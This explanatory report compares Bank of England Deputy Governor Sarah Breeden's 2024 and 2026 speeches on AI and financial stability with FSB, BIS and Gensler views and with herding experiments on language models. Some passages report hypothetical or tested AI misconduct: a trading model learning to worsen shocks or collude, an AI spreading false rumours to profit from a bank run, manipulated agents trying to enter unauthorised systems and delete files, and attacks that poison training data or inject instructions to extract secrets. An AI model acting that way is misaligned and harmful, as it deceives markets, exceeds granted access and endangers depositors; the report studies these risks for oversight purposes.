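# Sarah Breeden's views on AI and financial stability compared with those of the FSB, the BIS and other officials

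## What Sarah Breeden has said about AI

Sarah Breeden is the Deputy Governor for Financial Stability at the Bank of England. Financial stability is the financial system's ability to absorb shocks and keep providing payments, credit and insurance. Breeden has given two speeches on how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect it, in Hong Kong in October 2024 and in Sintra, Portugal, in June 2026. In Hong Kong she spoke of AI mainly as a new and opaque kind of model that financial firms were adopting with some caution. In Sintra she spoke about software that acts on its own, and her most pressing worry was cyber attacks.

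Breeden sits on the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the Bank of England committee that identifies and acts on risks to the UK financial system. Two international bodies work on the same questions. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which governments set up after the 2008 financial crisis, coordinates financial authorities across countries, but its decisions do not bind them. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, belongs to the world's central banks, provides them with services and publishes research for them.

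Regulators divide their work into microprudential and macroprudential policy. Microprudential policy concerns the safety and soundness of individual firms, such as whether a bank has enough capital or understands the models it uses to make loans. Macroprudential policy concerns the stability of the financial system as a whole. It exists because firms can each behave prudently and still do damage together. A fund that sells a falling asset protects itself, but if a hundred funds sell the same asset on the same morning, the price collapses and they all lose money.

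### The Hong Kong speech

In *Engaging with the machine*, Breeden (2024) told a conference of central bankers on 31 October 2024 that five features set AI apart from earlier modelling technology. She linked each feature to a financial danger.

AI models can change as they learn from new data, so their behaviour may drift from what their designers intended. Breeden gave the example of a trading model designed to make money, which could learn that it profits from making a price shock worse or from colluding with another AI model. This would be misalignment, in which an AI system pursues objectives that differ from what its users, the law or the public intended.

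AI models are also hard to explain. If a model rates a group of borrowers as safe, a bank may be unable to tell whether the model has found a real pattern that older methods missed or has made a mistake. Breeden asked how anyone would interrogate a model that classed sub-prime mortgages, which were at the centre of the 2008 crisis, as low-risk.

Foundation models are large AI models that firms adapt to many uses. Developers train them on so many datasets from different sources that it is also very hard to know whether poor or biased data has introduced errors.

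The fourth feature Breeden identified is economic. Foundation models cost so much to build that only a few companies can afford it, and users tend to choose the same few models. A fault in one of those models, or in the cloud service it runs on, could then affect many financial firms at once. Firms using the same model might also respond to a shock in the same way. Breeden described how this could turn into a crisis when traders have borrowed to fund their positions. Losses would force some of them to sell, which would push prices down and force further sales.

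Finally, AI models act autonomously and can make decisions without a senior manager who understands the reasons and answers for the result. Breeden conceded that human decisions can be opaque too, but regulators can hold a person to account.

The data, explanation and accountability problems mostly affect individual firms, so they are mostly a matter for microprudential rules. In the UK those rules are technology-agnostic, meaning they set the outcome a firm must achieve, whatever technology it uses. Breeden thought this approach had "worked pretty well" for AI so far. She did not believe the Bank yet needed to change it or to take macroprudential action. She raised the possibility of requirements on the companies that supply AI models, but only if firms came to use those models heavily for trading or core risk assessment.

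She argued for preparing anyway because regulators find it hard to deal with a technology's risks once its use has reached systemic scale. In a footnote, she cited the public opposition to London's attempt to ban Uber. Without policies ready, authorities could have to choose between tolerating a threat to financial stability and blocking a useful technology. So the Bank would set up a consortium of firms and AI experts, and the FPC would publish its own assessment.

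### What the 2024 survey showed

Much of the evidence in the speech came from a survey the Bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK financial markets. Of the nearly 120 firms that answered, 75% were already using AI. The common uses were fairly low-risk, with 41% of firms using it to improve internal processes and 26% for customer support. Fewer used it in activities that directly affect financial stability. Some 16% used it to assess credit risk (a further 19% planned to within three years), 11% for algorithmic trading (a further 9%) and 4% to manage capital (a further 10%).

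Breeden compared the 75% with 53% for 2022. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which published the full results three weeks later, gives a different baseline for 2022, with 58% of firms using AI and another 14% planning to. Breeden did not explain how the 53% was derived. The FSB cites 72% for the same year, which is the sum of the 58% and the 14%, so its figure appears to include firms that were only planning to use AI. On a like-for-like basis, the share of firms using AI rose from 58% to 75%, and the share using or planning to use it rose from 72% to 85%.

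Even that comparison is rough, because different firms answer each time and many do not answer. In the first survey, in 2019, the regulators approached almost 300 firms and 106 replied. Firms that do not use AI have less reason to respond, so the surveys may well overstate adoption.

Breeden also said in the speech that the top three providers supplied 44% of the third-party AI models in use, up from 18% in 2022. According to the full results, the Bank of England had asked each firm to name its top three suppliers, and the 44% is a share of the names given. Firms named the same few companies far more often than before, but the figure does not measure how heavily they relied on them.

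Breeden also said that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, split about evenly between cases with human intervention and cases that were completely automatic. In the published results, fully autonomous decision-making accounted for only 2% of uses, and automation with models that update themselves for another 2%. The self-updating models that headed Breeden's list were therefore still rare in UK finance in 2024, and most of the "completely automatic" cases probably used models that stayed fixed after training. The most common type of model was gradient boosting, an older technique that combines many simple decision trees.

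Breeden's concern about firms' understanding of AI had firmer support. Only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they partly understood it, largely because they used models bought from other companies.

### Between the speeches

The FPC published its assessment in its *Financial Stability in Focus* series in April 2025 and identified four areas to watch. Banks and insurers might come to rely on AI for core decisions, and a weakness shared by many models would then lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and misprice credit. AI could lead traders to take similar positions and react in similar ways under stress. Firms could come to depend on a few AI suppliers for essential services. AI could also strengthen cyber attackers as well as defenders. The committee also discussed Breeden's rogue trading model, warning that such models might learn that crises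 are profitable and act to cause them. It proposed no new rules but said it would monitor adoption and consider further measures if the risks grew.

A year later, the Bank's position on rules for individual firms had changed little. On 1 April 2026, Breeden and Sam Woods replied to three government ministers who had asked how regulators would support AI-driven innovation. Woods headed the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. The exchange appears in *The Bank Of England And The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's Response* (Breeden and Woods, 2026). The regulators planned to make AI a supervisory priority for 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026). Firms had told them that existing frameworks did not block safe adoption of AI, but that they wanted practical guidance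 and closer scrutiny of third-party models and data, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

### The Sintra speech

By June 2026 Breeden thought the technology itself was advancing faster. In *Agents of change*, a speech the Bank published on 30 June, Breeden (2026) cited measurements by the AI evaluation group METR of the length of software tasks that the latest models can complete. That length was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. She suspected that the pace had quickened again since then, given the spring's advances in models that find security flaws. "We were surprised this Spring," she said, and told central banks to expect more surprises.

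Breeden also saw AI agents as different in kind from early generative AI, which produced content on request. An agent carries out a sequence of actions on its own to reach a goal. She expected agents to do three kinds of work that matter to central banks: finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, trading, and making payments.

Breeden's "most proximate" concern was cyber attack. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the UK government's AI Security Institute had described a step change in what AI agents could do in this field. Defenders can use such models to find flaws in their own systems, but they then have to fix them quickly. Once a software company releases a patch, attackers can study it to identify the flaw and attack anyone who has not yet installed it. Breeden estimated that openly available models were only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed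 ones, and the open models' safeguards can be broken. Rushing updates is also risky. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world with no attacker involved.

For that reason she wanted authorities to plan for outages at several firms at once, and to think about recovery as well as defence. Breeden asked whether cyber failures need an equivalent of deposit insurance, which gives customers access to their money when a bank fails financially. One option would be for banks to take over each other's basic functions in an emergency, under a scheme like the one Ukraine launched in 2022. Another would be to require key firms to keep a completely separate backup system, or to be able to rebuild their core systems from scratch.

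She was more tentative about trading. She cited evidence that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but said this could change quickly. Agents that respond in similar ways to the same triggers could amplify volatility, she said, especially if their objectives drift. She mentioned that the Bank was simulating agent behaviour with partners, and raised the idea of a mechanism to limit or stop trading across the market.

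Shoppers were mainly using AI agents for recommendations and still completing purchases themselves, but technology companies and payment systems were working to automate the purchase too. That will require settling how a customer consents to an agent making many purchases, and who pays when it buys the wrong thing or is deceived by a fraudster. There is also a risk that each AI company and payment system develops its own protocol, leaving customers inside closed networks.

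Breeden expressed the same doubt about trading and payments. She said that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a human to approve everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic". An agent's advantage is that it takes many steps quickly, and having a person check each one would remove most of that advantage. She said firms might need "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks" but did not say what these would contain.

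### What changed between the two speeches

The clearest change is in the prominence Breeden gave cyber risk. In Hong Kong she discussed it briefly, using the example of criminals making phishing messages more convincing with deepfakes. In Sintra she discussed it first and made her most concrete proposals about it.

Breeden's view of human oversight also shifted. In 2024 she asked where regulators might accept automated decisions, and where and how much they should want a human in the loop. By 2026 she had concluded that human approval could not be the general answer. That means relying more on controls built into the agents and the markets around them, which are harder for a supervisor to check than who the responsible manager is.

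Breeden's position on rules changed less. She did not repeat her 2024 judgement that the Bank did not yet need a different approach, but she did not announce that it now did. She sounded more urgent about international work. She had said in Hong Kong that policy work "might well be premature", but in Sintra she urged authorities not to wait for a crisis before building cooperation.

In her Sintra speech, Breeden did not mention biased training data or the difficulty of explaining a model's output, two of the original five features, and she mentioned dependence on a few providers only in passing. This is weak evidence that her views had changed, because the speech was much shorter than the first and she gave it on a panel, as Central Banking reported in *Agentic AI's 'step change' poses systemic cyber risks*.

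### Since Sintra

Breeden discussed AI again in September 2026, in the Knowledge at Wharton video interview *AI and Financial Regulation*. It covered how regulators can promote innovation while protecting financial stability as AI becomes more autonomous.

The following month the Bank and the FCA published a new survey, which gives a first check on her Sintra speech. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Few firms were ready to give agents the most sensitive tasks. Even counting plans for the coming year, at most 9% foresaw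 letting them carry out trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

Those answers fit Breeden's ranking of her concerns. Agentic trading and payments were still mostly in the future, while 57% of respondents already rated the risk of large-scale AI-related cyber attacks as high or severe, and 80% gave that rating for the next one to three years. These figures reflect firms' opinions, not the number of actual attacks.

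The new figures also suggest that Breeden should have spent more time in Sintra on her older worry about outside suppliers. The table combines the Bank of England's 2024 results with later figures from DIGIT and from Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. A system is "high-materiality" if the firm itself rates its impact on the business as large.

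| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms responding | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality systems as a share of all AI systems | 16% | 7% |

Most of the growth was in low-stakes systems, but more than half of the important systems now came from outside suppliers. Wraight notes that 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI they had built, but only 24% reported deep knowledge of the AI they had bought, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. The regulators cautioned against comparing rounds directly because the respondents and the questions had changed. Participation was also voluntary, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026).

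The FPC has extended two of the points Breeden made in Sintra. She had warned that debt was funding a growing share of the AI investment boom, so a fall in AI-related asset prices could do more damage. In November the Bank estimated that the largest technology firms would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial Stability* (2026).

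The committee's November assessment of agents covered bank deposits as well as trading. Even if every agent worked as intended, their widespread use could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to react. For example, thousands of agents could drain a bank of cash by moving households' savings at the same time to whichever bank pays the most. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited for now, but wants safeguards to grow with the authority and independence that firms give them.

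## How the FSB and the BIS see the same risks

The Financial Stability Board published its main assessment of AI on 14 November 2024, two weeks after Breeden spoke in Hong Kong. The Bank for International Settlements had published one that June. Both institutions found much the same dangers in the financial system as she did. The FSB took cyber attacks more seriously than she did at the time, and the BIS gave much of its attention to the wider economy, which she mostly left aside. By the autumn of 2026 Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair and Governor of the Bank of England, had joined Breeden in putting cyber attacks first.

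### The FSB's four vulnerabilities

The FSB's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) updated a study from 2017. The FSB uses "vulnerability" to mean a weakness that builds up in the financial system and that a shock can turn into a wider disruption. It identified four that AI could worsen: dependence on a few outside suppliers, markets that move together, cyber attacks, and models or data that firms cannot properly check.

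Banks that develop AI systems buy or rent specialised chips, often run their systems on cloud services, and usually start from a foundation model that a technology company has trained. A few companies dominate chips and cloud services, and some sell several of these products. Breeden had traced the concentration of AI suppliers to the cost of building foundation models. The FSB judged that model-building was the most competitive part of the supply chain, and that chip design and manufacture were the most concentrated. The difference matters for policy because requiring banks to use several model suppliers would do little about a chip shortage that hit all of those suppliers together.

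The FSB also worried about programming assistants. If many banks rely on the same few tools to write and maintain the software behind payments and loans, they could all end up with the same flaw. How serious these risks are depends on how widely firms use AI, how essential the AI services become and how easily firms could replace them.

The FSB and Breeden agreed closely on markets. The FSB applied the same argument to lending and insurance pricing as well as trading. It thought language models would have minimal effect if firms used them mainly to draft and search documents.

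Breeden and the FSB differed most on cyber attacks, which Breeden had discussed only briefly. The FSB cited research in which language models carried out successful attacks on their own. It also warned that AI systems give attackers new targets, because an attacker can corrupt the data a model learns from or feed the model instructions that make it reveal confidential information. The FSB expected criminals to gain more than defenders at first, because banks were adopting generative AI cautiously and criminals had less reason for caution.

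The last of the four, which the FSB calls model risk, data quality and governance, covers Breeden's points about explanation, training data and accountability. The FSB was particularly concerned about crises, when models are more likely to make large errors. A firm that cannot explain its model will struggle to find and correct those errors quickly. It may also struggle to find independent experts who understand the model well enough to challenge it.

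### The rumour and the short sale

The FSB treated misalignment separately and took its example from a June 2024 speech by Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator. In his example, an AI system whose goal is to make as much money as possible bets that a bank's shares will fall, then spreads false information about the bank so that depositors rush to withdraw their money. If they do, the shares drop and the system profits. The system can do this without being told to lie, because its designers failed to specify everything it must not do to reach its goal.

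In Hsu's version, the system starts the crisis, as in the FPC's later warning, whereas Breeden's rogue trading model makes an existing shock worse. The rumour scenario is hypothetical, but there is more evidence for collusion, which Breeden and the BIS also raised. The FSB cited studies in which pricing algorithms learned to charge higher prices without communicating with each other.

### Missing data and three recommendations

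The FSB said it lacked the data to judge how likely these dangers were. Some authorities had information about AI at the firms they regulate, but it tended to come irregularly and from narrow groups of firms. They knew even less about lightly regulated firms. Even when authorities knew that lenders used AI in credit decisions, they found it hard to tell whether the AI was central or a minor aid. Many regulators also lacked the skills to find out. In a survey of 64 regulators, most reported a shortage of data science expertise.

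The FSB recommended that national authorities, international standard-setters and the FSB itself consider how to fill the gaps in the data, assess whether existing rules deal adequately with the dangers, and improve their ability to supervise AI, partly by sharing information across borders. Breeden had taken a similar position in Hong Kong, though she had also named requirements on the companies that supply AI models as a possible next step.

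### The BIS and the wider economy

The BIS wrote *Artificial intelligence and the economy*, Chapter III of its 2024 Annual Economic Report, for central banks. Most central banks set interest rates as well as watching over the financial system, so the chapter had to cover what AI might do to output, jobs and prices.

The BIS was more interested than Breeden in what finance could gain from AI. Correspondent banks, which carry payments across borders for other banks, have been withdrawing from the business because the returns are small compared with the penalties for letting illicit money through. AI could make the necessary checks cheaper and more accurate, and so reverse this trend. In lending, it could find what the BIS calls "invisible primes", reliable borrowers whose credit scores make them look risky.

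That second example is the optimistic version of Breeden's question about sub-prime mortgages. More people get loans they can repay if the model assesses such borrowers correctly, but the bank builds up losses if it doesn't. A supervisor who cannot examine how the model works may not discover the error until borrowers miss repayments.

The BIS saw the same two system-wide dangers as Breeden. The first was dependence on a few suppliers, which it attributed partly to "data gravity": companies with more data build better tools, which attract more users and generate still more data, so a few companies pull ahead. The second was that firms using the same algorithms might hoard cash or sell assets at the same time, too quickly for any human to intervene.

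Much of the rest of the chapter is about macroeconomics. The BIS expected AI to raise productivity, and so the amount the economy can produce. It cited early studies of particular jobs, which found, for instance, that software developers using an AI assistant could code more than twice as many projects a week. The BIS also expected AI to raise demand. Companies around the world spent more than $150 billion on AI in 2023, and consumers might buy more if it helped them find what they wanted. The effect on wages and jobs would depend on how much AI raised productivity, how many new tasks it created and how many workers it displaced.

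Inflation tends to ease if AI raises production first, and to rise if companies and households spend more before the extra output arrives. The BIS also expected AI to help firms adjust their prices more quickly when conditions change, which would give a central bank less time to respond to a shock.

One premise of this analysis is now out of date. In June 2024 the BIS thought AI could not yet do work that requires logical reasoning and judgement, and suggested that workers whose tasks need reasoning might be the ones to benefit. By October 2025 the FSB listed models designed to reason in several steps among the past year's notable developments. AI may therefore displace a larger number of skilled workers than the BIS assumed. That could also threaten financial stability, as the FSB noted in 2024, because people who lose their jobs may stop repaying their loans.

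The BIS also wanted central banks to use AI themselves. In one of its experiments, Project Aurora, researchers created artificial payment data with money laundering hidden in it. They tested detection methods on data from single banks, data pooled within a country and data pooled across borders. Machine learning beat the rule-based methods that most countries use and was particularly effective on pooled data. The BIS drew the wider lesson that central banks should share data, tools and experience. It was more cautious about using AI to predict crises, which are too rare and too varied to give a model enough to learn from, and recommended combining AI with human judgement for that task.

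Breeden's Hong Kong speech was mainly about how financial firms use AI and what regulators should do about it. In Sintra she said more about central banks' own work, such as planning for outages and simulating AI agents. That brings her focus closer to that of the BIS, although she was still concerned with financial stability and the BIS with the whole economy.

### The FSB's work since 2024

The FSB first followed up on the lack of data. In early 2025 it surveyed its members on how they monitor AI and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that a large majority of these authorities collected some data on the use of AI, but they defined AI in different ways, mostly relied on voluntary answers and often asked only occasionally.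 The FSB concluded that monitoring was "still at an early stage".

The survey also showed that authorities watch some dangers much more closely than others. Many asked firms about AI from outside suppliers and about how they govern their models. Few collected any data on whether AI was making markets move together, and some of those only asked firms to rank the danger against others. This may be one reason officials report little sign of AI-driven herding.

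The FSB thought cheaper AI models that anyone can download, new companies offering them and more competition in chips could make banks less dependent on a few suppliers. But it also saw large technology companies combining models, computing power and data storage in one business, which could make banks more dependent on them.

In June 2026 the FSB moved from monitoring to advice. It published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report requested by the United States, which held the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The report lists 12 practices for financial firms. The first four apply to the whole organisation and include the board's responsibility for AI strategy. The next six cover individual AI systems, from the first risk assessment through the choice of model and data to testing and human oversight. The last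 two cover cyber security and outside suppliers. The FSB calls the list a menu and expects large, complex firms to do more than small ones.

The final version came out on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers after the consultation. In one of its case studies, testers at a large life insurance company found that they could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent in the test tried to delete data files. This example is more concrete than the rumour scenario of 2024.

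The 12 practices would help with the problems that Breeden called microprudential, but they would do less for the system as a whole. None is specifically about markets moving together, which was one of the four vulnerabilities the FSB identified in 2024. Advice on how banks should adopt AI also can't stop criminals from using AI to attack them. At most, it can help banks prepare, for example by including AI-driven attacks in their security exercises.

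The FSB also advises firms to match human oversight to the risk and autonomy of each system. This is compatible with Breeden's view that people cannot realistically approve everything an agent does. The advice will be hardest to apply to an agent that is risky enough to need close supervision but acts too fast for anyone to provide it.

### Which danger comes first

Bailey's emphasis shifted towards AI during 2026. In April, he asked the G20 to watch government bond markets, asset valuations and private credit, which is lending by investment funds and other non-banks (FSB, 2026). His warning on AI was much stronger in a letter that the FSB published on 31 August. Central Banking noted in *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* that the letter gave AI a prominence it lacked in his previous two.

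Bailey regarded cyber attacks as the most immediate concern about the newest AI models, according to the FSB (2026). Breeden had called them her "most proximate" concern two months earlier, and the FSB's members had discussed them at a plenary meeting before her speech. Members worried that the new models could sharply increase cyber risks and that rushed software fixes could cause further problems (FSB, 2026), a point Breeden also made in Sintra. She concentrated on how banks would recover from an attack. Bailey wanted banks to prepare for recovery too, but he also asked governments to support the safe release of the models. Seers reported for Reuters that Bailey's letter warned that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced AI.

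Bailey gave more weight than Breeden to the failure of a major supplier. He warned that the financial sector's dependence on a handful of technology companies could undermine confidence across the system, and called for those companies to be more resilient. FSB members had already noted in November 2025 that disruption at a technology provider could have significant effects across the system (FSB, 2025). The Bank's latest survey supports Bailey's emphasis, as it found a rise in bought-in AI.

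The BIS treated correlated trading as the main danger to financial stability in its 2024 chapter, and the FSB put it among its top four. In 2026 Breeden treated it as a danger for later. The plans that firms reported in the Bank's survey give some support for her view, but the survey covers only UK firms that chose to answer. Lightly regulated funds might be the first to hand trading over to AI, and they are among the firms authorities know least about.

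A fall in AI investment is a different kind of danger because it could hurt even banks that do not use AI. Breeden and Bailey both raised it, but Breeden was concerned about borrowing to build AI and Bailey about borrowing by investors. Investors have been using more debt to buy shares and bonds while prices are high and optimism about AI is strong. The letter also mentioned the investments that AI-related companies make in one another, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026).

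Companies building AI may struggle to repay their bonds if it earns less than they hope. If AI shares fall, investors who borrowed to buy them may have to sell quickly, which would push prices down further. Both could happen at once, since disappointing earnings would probably lower share prices too.

"Most immediate" and "most proximate" describe how soon a danger might arrive, not how much damage it would do. A collapse in AI investment could do more damage than a cyber attack even if it came later. Bailey still addressed market dangers in his October letter, which again covered government bonds and private credit as well as AI. The safe adoption of AI will remain an important part of the FSB's agenda in 2027, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026).

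### How independent these views are

The Bank of England, the FSB and the BIS are too closely linked to count as three independent sources. The Bank is a member of the FSB, and its Governor, Andrew Bailey, now chairs the FSB. The BIS hosts the FSB's secretariat. Bailey's position cannot explain the agreement in 2024, when Klaas Knot, the president of the Dutch central bank, was chair (FSB, 2024), but the institutions were already relying on each other's work.

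The FSB cited the BIS chapter several times in its 2024 report. Both institutions reported that most central bank cyber experts expected generative AI to bring more benefits than risks for security, and both almost certainly drew on the same survey. In its 2026 consultation, the FSB cited Breeden among its sources on the benefits of AI and used the Bank's 2024 survey as evidence of which firms were furthest ahead.

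The officials' shared view may still be right, but they read the same research and meet regularly, so it is better to treat it as one judgement and look for evidence from elsewhere. The AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview provide some evidence on cyber attacks. Officials have nothing comparable for AI-driven herding, which most of the FSB's members do not yet measure.

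## Gary Gensler's warning about herding, and the evidence

Gary Gensler gave the best-known warning about AI-driven herding. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US capital markets, from 2021 to January 2025. Herding means market participants acting alike, whether because they imitate one another or because they use similar models and data. Gensler worried mainly about the second cause.

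### A few models behind many firms

Gensler made the argument before he joined the SEC, in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), which he wrote with Lily Bailey when both were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They warned that wide use of deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, could make financial firms more uniform and more interconnected. They expected existing rules to fall short because regulators had written them for older kinds of data analysis.

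In *SEC Chair Gensler Speaks About the Financial Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Gensler expected a few models to dominate, for much the same reasons as Breeden and the BIS: models are expensive to build, and a popular one brings in data that helps its owner improve it. Financial firms that rely on the same model, or buy data from the same supplier, receive the same signal and make similar decisions.

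In *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, a speech at Yale the following February, Gensler (2024) referred to a scene in the film *Her* in which a man learns that his AI companion is also talking to 8,316 others. Gensler asked his audience to imagine 8,316 financial institutions relying on one model or data source.

Gensler thought the guidance on how firms should test and monitor their models needed updating, but that even better guidance would not be enough, because it deals with the risk a model poses to the firm using it. The Hill quoted him as saying that most regulation is about "individual institutions", whereas the danger from AI is "horizontal".

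Gensler made his strongest statement about the likelihood of a crisis in a Financial Times interview in October 2023. He called an AI-triggered crisis within a decade "nearly unavoidable" unless the government intervened, according to The Washington Times (2023), which noted that he was seeking support for an AI rule at the time. He was more cautious in his two speeches, saying that AI "may play a central role" in the official post-mortems of a future crisis. He gave no probability in either, and "nearly unavoidable" is best read as a regulator's judgement, not a forecast from a model.

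### Ten firms, one model

A supervisor who looks only at average sales could miss the danger. Suppose ten firms hold the same bond, and each has a 10% chance of selling it on any given day. If each firm uses its own model and the models' decisions are independent, an average of one firm sells per day. If all ten use the same model and data, the average is still one, but all ten sell on about 10% of days and none sell on the others.

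| | Ten independent models | Two models, five firms on each | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of sellers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Chance that nobody sells | 35% | 81% | 90% |
| Chance that all ten sell | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

The variance measures how widely the number of sellers is spread around its average. With independent models, it is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9. With one shared model, it is ten times larger, because the ten firms act as a single seller ten times the size.

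Each firm has the same 10% chance of selling in all three columns, so a supervisor who examined one firm would see no difference. The market with a shared model would also look calmer on most days, because no firm sells on nine days out of ten, compared with about one day in three when the models are independent. A long quiet spell is therefore poor evidence that the market is safe.

Real firms would fall between these extremes, because they have different clients, risk limits and data even when they use the same model. Even a moderate correlation of 0.3 between any two firms' decisions would raise the variance to about 3.3, nearly four times what it is with independent models.

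How far the example applies depends on how many firms share a model and whether its output determines what they sell. The Bank of England's surveys suggest that firms increasingly buy AI from outside suppliers, but few let it trade by itself.

The FSB cited Gensler and Bailey's paper when it warned about correlated markets in 2024. It added that firms may rely on the same data without knowing it, because model suppliers often keep their training data secret. But it also said AI could have the opposite effect. If AI makes it easier to design a strategy for each fund or client, investors could behave less alike. AI could also lower barriers to entry and bring a wider range of investors into the market.

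That is a reasonable objection to Gensler, but customised models may still have much in common. The FSB noted that firms adapting a language model usually start with one that a technology company has already trained, and that many of these models were trained partly on the same web pages. Two funds could therefore follow different strategies on ordinary days but make the same mistake in a crisis.

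### What Breeden and Hall add

Breeden accepts Gensler's mechanism but adds that traders who have borrowed are then forced to sell. In Hong Kong she also said that models might exploit other firms' strategies, or that their objectives might drift. Neither problem requires firms to share a model, so having more suppliers would not prevent them.

Breeden's Hong Kong speech cited a speech by Jonathan Hall, a former trader and an external member of the Financial Policy Committee. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Hall imagined two future trading systems, which he called Val and Flo.

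Val estimates what an asset is worth, then buys it if the price is lower and sells it if the price is higher. It does this better than people can, so investors move their money to systems like Val and human traders leave the market. Prices become more accurate, but the profit on each trade shrinks as more money goes into it, and funds borrow more to keep their returns up. Then something happens that Val has not learned to handle. Hall compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel laureates. It almost collapsed in 1998, after four years in which many banks and funds had hired mathematicians to make similar trades.

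Flo studies other traders instead. If it expects a large fund to keep selling, it sells too, even when the asset is already cheap, which pushes the price further from its true value. Flo might learn that it makes the most money in turmoil and start making shocks worse. Its managers might see no sign of this on a normal day.

Hall called his analysis an extended thought experiment. He acknowledged that Val and similar systems might be as varied as human traders, and thought that AI could increase diversity at first and reduce it later. He said his view that markets would eventually become more correlated was an intuition. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

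### Do language models follow the crowd?

Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested whether language models copy other traders in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 financial professionals in London, replacing the people with four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

In the experiment, an asset turns out to be worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can also see what earlier traders did. They trade one at a time, and a computerised market maker adjusts the price after each trade. Herding here means ignoring your own signal to do what most earlier traders did.

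In one of the two main versions, the market maker knows the traders have real information and adjusts the price fully, so traders do best by following their own signals. In the other, the market maker doubts that anything has happened and adjusts the price too slowly, so earlier trades contain information that the price does not yet reflect, and copying them can be profitable.

Hansen and Lee (2026) presented updated results at a Bank of Finland conference in June. When following the signal was always best, the models followed it fully in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. When copying others could be better, the figures were 97% and 51%. The professionals herded in about 5% of decisions in the first version and 6% in the second, while the models never herded in either.

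This suggests language models could make some bubbles less likely, but it does not mean they traded well. In one round, four earlier traders had bought and one had sold, and the price had risen to 62. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 if its signal was good and 30 if it was bad, as if the earlier trades carried no information. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought with either signal.

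Hansen and Lee then told the models when copying would be profitable, and the models herded in 47% of decisions. Hansen and Lee regard these instructions as a rough stand-in for the tuning a financial firm would do before using a model to trade. If they are right, the finding that untuned models do not herd is weak evidence of how the systems firms would use will behave.

The main result doesn't contradict Gensler's warning either, because he expected firms to receive the same signal, whereas each trader in the experiment got a separate one. In the version where copying could be profitable, three of the four models bought on every good signal and sold on every bad one. Ten firms using any of those three models would make identical trades if they all received the same signal, without copying one another.

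The models also shared some human habits, such as associating green with good news and red with bad. The original signals were white and blue. When Hansen and Lee used green for good news and red for bad, the models followed their signals 99% of the time. When they swapped the colours, the share fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the models would have sold on good news and bought on bad. Models that learn from similar text could share other quirks that nobody has tested for.

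Another group of researchers came closer to Gensler's scenario by filling each market with 20 copies of one model. The copies received the same prompt and traded for profit without knowing who the other traders were, according to the survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025). Human traders tend to produce bubbles and crashes in this kind of experiment. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that the models kept prices close to the asset's underlying value but ended with more similar portfolios than human traders did.

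Hansen and Lee note that these traders had enough information about dividends and interest rates to calculate what the asset was worth. A shared model does little harm when it is right, but the sub-prime mortgages in Breeden's example are a harder case because a model could misjudge their value, and every firm using it would then make the same mistake.

### Algorithms that learn to collude

Hall also described a simulation by the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji that is more relevant to Flo than to Val. In it, trading algorithms with better information than other market participants learned by trial and error. Nobody had designed them to collude, but in some settings they earned profits almost as high as a full cartel would.

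When prices were not very noisy, the algorithms kept profits high by learning to hold back as long as the price suggested that their rivals were holding back too, and to change their behaviour when it did not. When prices were noisier, each algorithm learned to trade too cautiously, which had the same effect.

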